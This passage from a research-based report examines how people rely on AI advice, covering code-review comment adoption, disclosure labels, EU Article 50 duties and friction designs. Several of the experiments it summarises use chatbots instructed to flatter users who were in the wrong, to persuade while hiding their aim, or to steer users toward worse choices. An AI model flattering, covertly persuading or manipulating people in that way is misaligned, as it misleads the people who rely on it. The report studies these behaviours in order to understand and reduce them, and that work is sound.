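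*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) measures a broader outcome, whether the project accepted the pull request at all. Projects accepted 45.20% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. This difference is weak evidence of how developers weigh AI comments. People may not bother to review a change they don't want, and projects would probably reject such a change whatever the AI wrote.

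### Does the type of comment explain the gap?

Developers might act on human comments more often because people comment on different things than AI agents do. Over 95% of the AI comments in Zhong and colleagues' data suggested a code improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers also asked questions and passed on knowledge about the project, such as the new name of a component. Developers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that shared such knowledge, and AI agents rarely made suggestions of this kind.

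But the gap was just as large when both made the same type of suggestion.

| Type of suggestion | AI suggestions adopted | Human suggestions adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the code | 16.8% of 53,501 | 59.2% of 20,166 |
| Fixing a defect | 16.7% of 33,019 | 53.7% of 616 |

The mix of comment types explains none of the gap, at least with categories this broad. If human suggestions had been split between these two types in the same proportions as the AI's, developers would have adopted about 57% of them, close to the 56.5% they did adopt.

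Vague comments don't explain why developers acted on fewer of the AI tools' suggestions either. Sun and colleagues separated comments that made a specific, usable point from those that only summarised the code or gave general advice, such as to test thoroughly. Their published figures imply that developers acted on about 75% of the specific comments from humans, about 25% of those from the best AI tool, and between 1% and 7% of those from each of the other three. These tools mostly ran on models that are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

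Comments of the same type can still differ in how much they matter. Renaming a variable and reorganizing a whole file could both count as improving the code. Writing a suggestion also takes people time, so they probably save suggestions for points they think are worth making. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 57% of the conversations that AI agents started contained suggested code, compared with 21% of those that people started.

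Atlassian's much smaller gap is consistent with this. Its tool discards many comments before developers see them. One AI model checks whether a comment fits the code, and a second estimates whether developers are likely to act on it. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* also says the tool targets the kinds of issue developers most often act on. Human comments were not filtered this way, so the filter may explain much of the difference between Atlassian's results and those from GitHub. But a single company with compulsory code review differs from open-source projects in many other ways. Atlassian was also testing its own product, and the two rates in the table come from only the last week of a year-long trial.

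The second model learned from over 50,000 earlier comments, each marked with whether it had led to a code change, so it learned which comments developers act on, and those aren't always correct. If developers tend to accept a certain kind of plausible mistake, and the first check misses it, the filter could let more of those mistakes through.

### Were developers right to reject the comments?

A low adoption rate could mean that developers under-rely on AI, or that many of the AI's comments are bad. None of these studies showed developers the same comment under both an AI's name and a person's, so they can't isolate the effect of the source.

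Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. In 28.7% of these cases the suggestion was incorrect, and in another 16.4% it was unnecessary or someone had already dealt with the problem. In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the AI's comment may have been useful even though the researchers counted the suggestion as rejected. But most AI comments get no reply, and developers may have had other reasons for ignoring those.

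Agents often lacked necessary context. In the threads that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers most often rejected a comment because they had written the code that way on purpose, and second most often because the comment was incorrect. Google's teams had a similar problem with an agent that could read the files they shared with it but couldn't identify which ones were still relevant.

Human reviewers also have authority that agents often lack. On many projects, a change needs a person's approval, so a developer may accept a reviewer's suggestion to avoid a delay. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this authority rather than developers' judgement of the advice. Agents may also have more influence when someone asks for their advice, since Sun and colleagues found that developers were more likely to act on AI comments when someone had deliberately triggered the review.

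The human rate may include some AI advice. Zhong and colleagues identified AI agents by their account names, so a suggestion that a developer copied from a chatbot and posted from their own account counts as human. Nobody knows how many of these suggestions there were, or whether developers adopted them as readily as a colleague's own ideas.

Developers turned down five out of six AI suggestions in Zhong and colleagues' data, but AI agents still supplied about half of the suggestions that ended up in the code, because they made more than three times as many suggestions as people did. Multiplying the numbers of suggestions by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted from AI and 14,500 from people.

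These rates combine right and wrong comments, so none of them measures over-reliance. A developer who adopts 17% of an agent's suggestions could be choosing the best ones or accepting many mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly longer and more complex than adopted human ones, but that doesn't mean the suggestions were wrong.

People who ask a question in a channel may be easier to persuade than developers whose code is under review. A developer has already written a solution and, like the judge in a judge-advisor experiment, may favour it. The employee who asked a question on Meta's forum presumably didn't have one. Developers also usually have tests to run and need a colleague to approve the change, whereas a reader can follow a forum answer immediately.

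### Fewer comments from people

People at Atlassian may have spoken up less when an agent was present. Pull requests with comments from the company's AI tool had an average of 2.87 human comments, about 36% fewer than the 4.45 on those without. The two groups may have involved different kinds of code changes, but human comments also fell across the company's projects after the tool became widely available. The typical pull request with AI comments was finished about 31% sooner.

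Tantithamthavorn and colleagues see this as a lighter workload for reviewers, which is plausible if the AI catches small problems before a person has to mention them. But in a separate test on past pull requests, only 7% had an AI comment that matched a human reviewer's in both place and meaning. Some of the missing human comments may therefore be points that nobody raised, because reviewers looked less closely after seeing that the AI had checked the code. Review times and comment counts can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require counting the defects that got past review before and after the tool arrived.

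## Do labels that disclose AI authorship change what people do with the advice?

A label is one of the easiest safeguards a company can add to an agent's messages, and European Union law has required one in many settings since 2 August 2026. According to Meta, the agent's post that led to the company's data exposure had a disclaimer in the footer, but an employee followed the advice anyway. One incident can't show how well labels work in general, but three large experiments published in 2026 compared people who saw a label with people who didn't. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no detectable difference to how much it influenced them, and only a label that disclosed what the AI was trying to do had a clear effect.

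### What a label would have to change

Whether a label can work depends on what it adds to what the reader already knows.

| Kind of label | Example | When it could improve a reader's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "An AI wrote this message" | The reader had another author in mind, whose answers deserve more or less weight than an AI's |
| Known faults | "AI can make mistakes" | The reader had overrated the AI, and has some way to find the bad answers |
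| Intent | "This agent has instructions to recommend our own products" | The reader had thought the advice was impartial |
| Accuracy on this question | "I found no current document on this, so I'm guessing" | The label appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones |

An identity label can have little effect on readers who already know that an AI is the author. In the earlier example, an engineer reads an unsigned estimate that is equally likely to come from a specialist or a less accurate agent. The best weight on the estimate is about 0.62, and a label identifying the agent should lower it to 0.50. But if the engineer is already 98% sure that the agent wrote it, the best weight without a label is 0.504, so the label should barely change it. If the agent is as accurate as the specialist, the label shouldn't change the weight at all. So an identity label that doesn't change people's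 behaviour hasn't necessarily failed.

A warning about an agent's known faults applies equally to every answer it gives. Like a hedge on every message, the warning can make people more cautious without helping them tell which answers are right.

A label specific to the question at hand can do better if it is accurate enough. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a flag appears on 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. A reader who checks only the 17 flagged answers will look at 8 of the 10 errors, and only 2 of the 83 unflagged answers are wrong. Such flags are hard to produce. Villavicencio and colleagues gave people typical uncertainty estimates, but these didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes.

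### Warnings about a chatbot that takes your side

AI researchers call a system sycophantic if it flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels protect people from such a system. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding somebody, in a live eight-turn chat. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, had instructions to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified.

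A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The identity label read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The flattery warning identified the chatbot as an AI and said it might take people's side and validate them when they were in the wrong. The longest banner added that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

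Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and said how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened." The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the group without a label.

| Banner | Trust in the AI's morals | Trust in its performance | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
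|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity label | Less than 0.08 either way | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Flattery warning | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Flattery and harm warning | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The identity label had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both warnings reduced trust by a small but statistically significant amount. Even for the largest difference, 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw no label would have only about a 55% chance of trusting the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning. Neither warning had a significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends.

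The paper's title is a little too strong, because the experiment doesn't rule out a small effect on influence. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 standard deviations were too small to matter. The 95% interval for the flattery warning's effect on people's belief that they were right runs from −0.19 to +0.03, so a reduction larger than 0.15 remains possible. The longer warning gave a similar interval. The estimated drops in this belief (0.08 and 0.09) are close in size to the drops in performance trust (0.11), although only the drops in trust were statistically significant. The evidence that warnings fail to reduce influence is therefore weaker than the evidence that they slightly reduce trust.

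Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced them, and therefore how much influence a label could have removed. Earlier work that Ibrahim and colleagues build on compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, and found that flattery made people less willing to repair their relationships.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak results, none of which the experiment tested. A warning may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence comes from making them feel understood and validated. None of the labels reduced those feelings. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Or a warning may make people wrongly think they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more.

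In a channel, an agent is most likely to flatter the person who asks the question. If an engineer writes "It's safe to run this now, right?" and the agent agrees, other readers may take its reply as a second opinion. A warning that the agent "may agree with you" wouldn't obviously apply to them, because the agent wasn't agreeing with anything they had said.

### Disclosing the author and disclosing the aim

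The most informative experiment for separating identity from intent comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, they had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chat with an AI about one of 60 policy proposals. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and was instructed to win support for the proposal with facts and evidence and to hide this goal. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of two to six rounds.

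One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and had to wait at least ten seconds before continuing. The card explained that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person, and banners repeated this during the chat. A third group's card also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and wouldn't admit it, and said which position it would argue for. The card included the relevant part of those instructions.

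| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and persuasive intent | 6.3 points |

The identity label made no meaningful difference, and participants hadn't overlooked it, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it correctly afterwards. An ordinary significance test can't show that a label has no meaningful effect, because a study can fail to find a difference simply by having too few participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which works as follows:

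1. Before collecting data, they chose the smallest difference that would matter, 3.7 points in either direction (about 0.15 standard deviations).
2. They tested whether the label could have reduced persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and whether it could have increased persuasion by that much.
3. The data ruled out both possibilities at the 5% level, which leaves only differences smaller than 3.7 points.

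Running two such tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely between −3.7 and 3.7. The statistical model, which allowed for differences between policy issues, estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The result is therefore compatible with a reduction of about 2 points, or roughly 16% of the chatbot's effect, but not with a large one.

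Adding a disclosure of intent to the identity label cut persuasion by about half, or 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw both disclosures argued with the chatbot more in their heads, found it more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind it, but they weren't significantly angrier.

The most likely reason for the difference is that people learned nothing new from the identity label. In all three groups, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labeling an agent that posts under its own name in a workplace channel would probably add little too, because people there already know it is an AI.

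The intent label combined three pieces of information (the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim), and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which an earlier study had found people easy to persuade, and they warn that the effect may wear off as people get used to such labels. Nobody scored the policy positions as right or wrong, so weaker persuasion isn't evidence of better judgement, and some people may have resisted sound arguments.

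Most workplace agents have no instructions to change anyone's mind, but some may have aims that readers can't see. A supplier's agent might favour the supplier's more expensive plan, and a support agent might have instructions to close requests quickly. A label disclosing these aims would give an engineer a specific reason to ask whether a cheaper plan would do, or whether the suggested fix is only temporary. The label would depend on the company disclosing the instructions honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

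### When the label does tell people something new

Readers of a written message are often less sure who wrote it than people in a live chat, so an identity label gives them more information. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such labels with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and they attributed each message to "an expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or named no author.

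Of the people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI had written it. The label changed many people's beliefs about the author but didn't detectably change how much the message influenced them. On average the messages moved people's support by 9.7 points out of 100, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

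The AI label reduced the message's influence by 1.0 point relative to the human expert label, and by 1.8 points among participants who believed the labels, but either difference could be due to chance. Older participants, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. These results don't rule out a modest gain in influence when colleagues relay AI answers under their own names.

The word "expert" in the AI label may also have offset some distrust, so a plainer label, such as "AI-generated", might have reduced the message's influence. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge this and add that opinions of AI may have changed since 2024.

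Other research on source labels is mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. But people's ratings of how persuasive an argument is don't always match how much it changes their views. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

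*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. The meta-analysis found no overall difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do. This difference is another reason to be careful with studies that ask people whether they would follow an AI's advice.

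Labels on AI-generated images have had clearer effects. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible explanation is that a picture of a flooded street is good evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. The source also matters for some workplace messages. "Customers keep complaining about the new menu" is better evidence from a colleague who talks to customers than from an agent that may have generalised from two emails. An identity label may therefore matter more for reports of experience than for explanations a reader can follow, though none of these experiments compared the two.

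### Warnings that an AI may be mistaken

The most common warning on AI products is that they can make mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether this warning works better than their own warnings about flattery. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study of such disclaimers, proposes that they can create overconfidence by making an AI seem honest about its limits.

In one study, 52 people, mostly male and highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings of short advisory paragraphs on finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average ratings ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with the bold one, and placement had no significant effect.

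These ratings are hard to interpret because even participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them as moderate. The claim about overconfidence rests on a few written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Todkar did not compare participants' confidence with their accuracy. Hedged language has sometimes increased trust in an AI, so the idea is worth testing, but this study provides very little evidence for it.

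### Would technical answers be different?

These experiments covered personal disputes, public policy and general advice, where there is often no agreed right answer. None tested the kind of question people usually ask an agent at work. An engineer can test a command before relying on it, so a label could help by prompting a check, even if it didn't change the engineer's first impression. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, news readers checked sources more often when they saw an AI disclosure.

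A label might also have a larger effect on technical answers than on policy arguments, because the stated author probably matters more to readers who can't follow the explanation. It could either lower or raise their reliance on the advice. People sometimes give a number more weight when they think it came from an algorithm, so a label could increase over-reliance among the readers least able to notice an error.

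Few companies could measure a label's effect on their own staff, because doing so would take a large experiment. If 50% of readers followed a wrong answer without a label and 45% followed it with one, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with each person seeing one wrong answer. They would also need to show people right answers to find out whether the label made people reject those too.

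### Other reasons to label AI messages

Labels can be useful even if they don't change how much a message influences readers. Gallegos and colleagues note that labelling rules can help people choose what to read. Workplaces have at least three more reasons to identify an agent's messages, none of which requires readers to become more sceptical.

Labels can help a company trace errors. Suppose an agent gives a wrong command and colleagues copy it into two other threads and a wiki page. The company's log may include the original post, but a label that stays with the text would help people recognise the copies. If the agent took the command from an outdated document, the company could then correct the document and look for other answers based on it.

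A label can also help readers find the person responsible, but only if it names whoever asked for the work or maintains the agent, because an agent can't answer for a mistake. If the label only warns that the answer came from AI, a company can use it to blame the reader after an incident, even though the reader may have had no practical way to check the answer.

The last reason to label AI posts is respect for readers. People may want to know whether they are thanking, arguing with or confiding in a person, even if the answer wouldn't change what they do. This reason doesn't depend on how labels affect decisions, so persuasion experiments can't count against it.

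These three reasons justify an identity label on messages that an agent posts itself, where the label has almost no downside. Disclosure is harder to justify for colleagues who relay AI text, because people tend to trust them less once they disclose it. None of the three reasons means that a label protects people from wrong advice. The reasons also apply only if the label is accurate and consistently present, which the main workplace products don't guarantee.

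### How Slack and Microsoft Teams mark agents' messages

Slack leaves much of the labelling to the developers who build agents. *Agent design*, Slack's guide for these developers, recommends a name that describes the agent's function, such as "Recruit Assistant", an avatar that is clearly not human, and a disclaimer at the foot of each message. One sample disclaimer combines an AI label with a warning: "This tool uses AI to generate responses, so some information may be inaccurate."

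The guide also recommends two labels that would vary from message to message. When an agent acts through someone's identity, the developer should mark the action "on behalf of" that person. When the agent creates content that the person hasn't reviewed, a visible notice should say so. Readers could use this notice to identify unreviewed messages, which they can't do with a footer that is the same on every message.

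Slack's app marketplace rules refer to the design guide as a source of tips, so a reader can't assume that every agent follows it. Developers can also give an app permission to appear as a specific person, although Slack advises this only when a feature needs it. Slack warns on its help page about agents that they "can be wrong", but someone reading a thread has no particular reason to open that page.

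The standard label in Microsoft Teams puts the words "AI generated" beside the bot's name, according to Microsoft's *Bot messages with AI-generated content*. Readers see a warning that the content may be incorrect only if they hover over the label. Microsoft also recommends links to sources, which readers can check.

The Teams label doesn't appear automatically on every AI message, so a missing label doesn't mean that a person wrote the message. Microsoft's *Best practices* shows developers the line of code that adds the label, but in January 2026 the developer mj2148 reported on Microsoft's support forum that it didn't appear even after they copied the company's sample code. In 2024, when the feature was in preview, it worked in one-to-one and group chats but not in channels. A company that relies on the label should check that readers can see it where its agents post.

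### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the rules on disclosing AI, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The article's first paragraph covers AI systems that interact directly with people, including chatbots and agents. The provider must design the system so that people know by their first interaction with it that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can count as a provider.

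The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They list avoiding over-reliance as one purpose of the notice, but the notice only has to convey that the other party is an AI. Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. A single prominent notice before someone's first interaction will usually be enough, though riskier uses such as financial or health advice are likely to need reminders.

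Internal workplace agents aren't exempt as a group, but many will fall under the exception for obvious cases. The Commission's examples include an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, and a code review chatbot available only to professional developers. A helpdesk chatbot whose replies might seem human doesn't qualify. The table applies the guidelines to four common situations. The third answer is an inference because the guidelines don't discuss that case directly.

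| Situation at work | Does the first paragraph of Article 50 require a notice? |
|---|---|
| An agent answers trained staff under its own, clearly artificial name | Probably not, because it is obvious |
| A helpdesk agent answers staff who might take it for a person | Yes |
| An agent replies by itself through a colleague's account | Probably yes, because readers would think they were dealing with the colleague |
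| A colleague reviews an AI's answer and posts it | No, because the AI isn't interacting with the readers directly |

It is less clear whether the duty covers people who only read an agent's reply to somebody else. The first paragraph protects people who interact with the system, which may not include someone who reads a thread without posting. These readers would see a label on each message, but not a single notice shown to the person who tagged the agent.

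Another part of Article 50 requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The guidelines exclude source code and exempt strictly technical material that only a limited group of professionals inside the organisation will see, if the company has safeguards to keep it there. Software can detect the marks, but people reading a channel normally can't see them, so they are more useful for tracing AI text than for warning readers.

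Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. National authorities handle most enforcement. A company could comply fully by showing a notice like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, which left the chatbot's influence unchanged. The duty to notify also doesn't cover relayed answers, where readers are least likely to know that an AI was involved.

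## Does making people pause or answer first reduce over-reliance?

Unlike a label, friction adds a step before people can act on an answer, such as a wait or a question, in the hope that they will think first. In the best-known experiment, people followed fewer wrong answers with such a step, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Newer results are mixed. One procedure, in which a person and an AI answer separately, does seem to raise accuracy, mainly because people accept more of the AI's right answers, but they also accept more of its wrong ones.

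### Five kinds of friction

| Form | What the person has to do | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before the answer appears | The person starts on the problem and has a guess to compare with the answer |
| Advice on request | Click to see the answer | People who can manage alone never see it, and people who ask may read it with more interest |
| Required first answer | Commit to an answer before seeing the AI's | Any disagreement becomes obvious and calls for an explanation |
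| Prompt to find fault | Say what the AI has assumed, or why it may be wrong | Attention goes to the weak points of a fluent answer |
| Approval before posting | Read the agent's draft and release it | Somebody can catch an error before other readers act on it |

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step meant to make someone think at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. The theory is that people seldom weigh each recommendation from an AI and instead act on a general impression, such as "it's usually right", until something interrupts them.

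### Fewer wrong answers followed, but no better overall

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied forcing functions to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both the ingredient and the replacement, with reasons, and named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

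Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with or without a note when the AI was unsure. Others went through one of three forcing steps: waiting 30 seconds, clicking a button to see the suggestion, or giving a first answer that they could then change. The effects of the three steps did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
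|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps made people follow the AI's wrong suggestions less often, by 16 percentage points. But on questions where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the steps also made people miss some right answers. By a rough calculation from the published averages, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw a correct suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time when the suggestion was correct but they faced a forcing step. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the experiment as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

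If those effects held at other error rates, a forcing step would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. That figure is imprecise because the five-point loss is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. Still, a forcing step could lower accuracy for agents that are right far more often than the simulated AI was.

The gains also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of decisions that got both the ingredient to remove and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained by a similar amount, so the common summary that forcing steps mainly help people who enjoy effortful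 thinking is only partly right.

### Asking people to question the AI's plan

None of those steps asked people to look for a fault, but Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts that come closer. Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of AI writing, such as a product review analysis and a set of meeting minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

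Participants rated how ready the work was, saw their assigned prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The "assumptions" prompt had them choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had taken for granted. The "what if" prompt had them pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both prompts, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Feedback that accepted a draft containing an error counted as over-reliance.

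Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference. But neither prompt differed significantly from the control, so the simple comparisons don't show that stopping to question the plan was better than clicking "Proceed". Answering both prompts had no clear benefit either. People also misjudged what helped them, rating the what-if prompt as more helpful.

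The group that used the assumptions prompt also had the lowest rate of under-reliance, which suggests the prompt didn't make people reject good work, though the difference was not statistically significant. But in the paper's further analysis, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than in the control group.

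In the same analysis, people did better on the drafts with errors, but in the raw figures they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting inaccurate feedback by mistake, and its results would then favour the assumptions prompt over the control. The paper gives no sign of this, so the main finding is hard to rely on until someone resolves the conflict.

### A required reply and a null result

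Making people type something doesn't guarantee that they think about it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten scripted points. At one, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Some participants had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked and asked a question about the exchange when a separate AI detected manipulation. Half of these participants could dismiss the question, and the rest had to write a reply before continuing.

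People with no watchdog followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% for those given the question they could dismiss and 63.0% for those given the compulsory reply. The compulsory-reply rate did not differ significantly from either of the other two. With 30 people per group, this isn't evidence that the compulsory reply did harm, but it does count against the assumption that requiring more effort protects people more.

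One possible reason is the number of interruptions. The published error rates suggest that each person in the compulsory group had to write about 13 replies, nearly a third of them to alerts where the script called for no manipulation. The experiment also can't show whether people got better at judging the advice, because the reported measure covers only the manipulative recommendations, some of which were harmless, and leaves out how often people followed the chatbot's ordinary suggestions.

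A larger experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that an AI introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with recommendations from the biased AI. Time to think may help when people can check the advice against what they see, such as bread on a plate, but may do much less when the case description doesn't contain enough to settle the question.

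Changing the form of the advice may work better in such cases. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. A biased AI's recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the AI only flagged a description of the case without recommending a choice. An agent could similarly post "The last three runs with this setting failed" instead of "Don't use this setting". But if decisions stayed unbiased because the flags had little influence, people might easily ignore a good AI's flags too.

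### Friction that changes how people work with a chatbot

Two further experiments did not measure whether people followed wrong advice. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short opinion pieces alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six deliberately awkward ones. One of the six made people draft their own response before it replied. Another hid its text again after 15 seconds, and a third answered only with questions.

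All six versions increased workload and made people feel that the writing was more their own. The version that asked questions also helped them remember what they had written. But every version took longer, on average, than writing with no AI. The topics had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether friction reduces errors.

It does show how people get around steps meant to slow them down. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, and a participant reached the minimum by adding strings of repeated letters. Another participant pasted in the chatbot's earlier output. A company that makes staff write a reason before they use an agent's answer should expect some of them to take the reason from the agent.

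*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler approach called metacognitive feedback, which tells people how they have been using the AI so they can decide whether to change. In the experiment, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only when asked. After each problem, some saw a short note on how much of the work they had handed over, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next time. Everyone then took a test without AI.

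When the groups with and without a separate points scheme are combined, people who got the notes asked for the complete answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for those who didn't. They scored about 65% on the test, compared with 60%. Both differences were significant in the preregistered one-sided tests but would have narrowly missed significance in two-sided tests. People who practised without AI also scored 65%, so the notes may have prevented a loss from using AI, but they didn't lead to better scores than practising without it.

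The assistant's answers were correct, so this experiment didn't test whether people resist wrong ones. It is indirectly relevant to over-reliance because people who keep up a skill should be better at spotting an agent's mistakes later. By contrast, the reward and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment helped people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones.

### Keeping the two answers apart

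Forcing steps leave one person to decide between their own view and the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a procedure that removes this choice. They call it a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person answers the question without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI answers without seeing the person's.
3. If the answers match, that answer is final.
4. If they differ, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

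With two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that nobody asks the second person unless it matters. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Of 100 questions, the first person and the AI both get 56 right and both get 6 wrong. They disagree on the other 38, and the second person gets 70% of those right, or 26.6. The total is 82.6 right, more than a person or the AI would get alone.

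Berger and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the pooled data, the gain was about 4.5 points. The procedure required a second person in 22–49% of cases.

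This was a reanalysis, and no team worked this way. The researchers took answers that people had given without AI, paired those people in every possible combination, and calculated what the procedure would have decided. The simulated second person therefore didn't know there was a dispute, whereas a real one would know and might also see who had given which answer.

The gain came from under-reliance, not over-reliance. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

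| | Person with AI advice chose the AI's answer | Second person chose the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 20% | 53% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer. That protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected two-thirds of its corrections. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than showing people the advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

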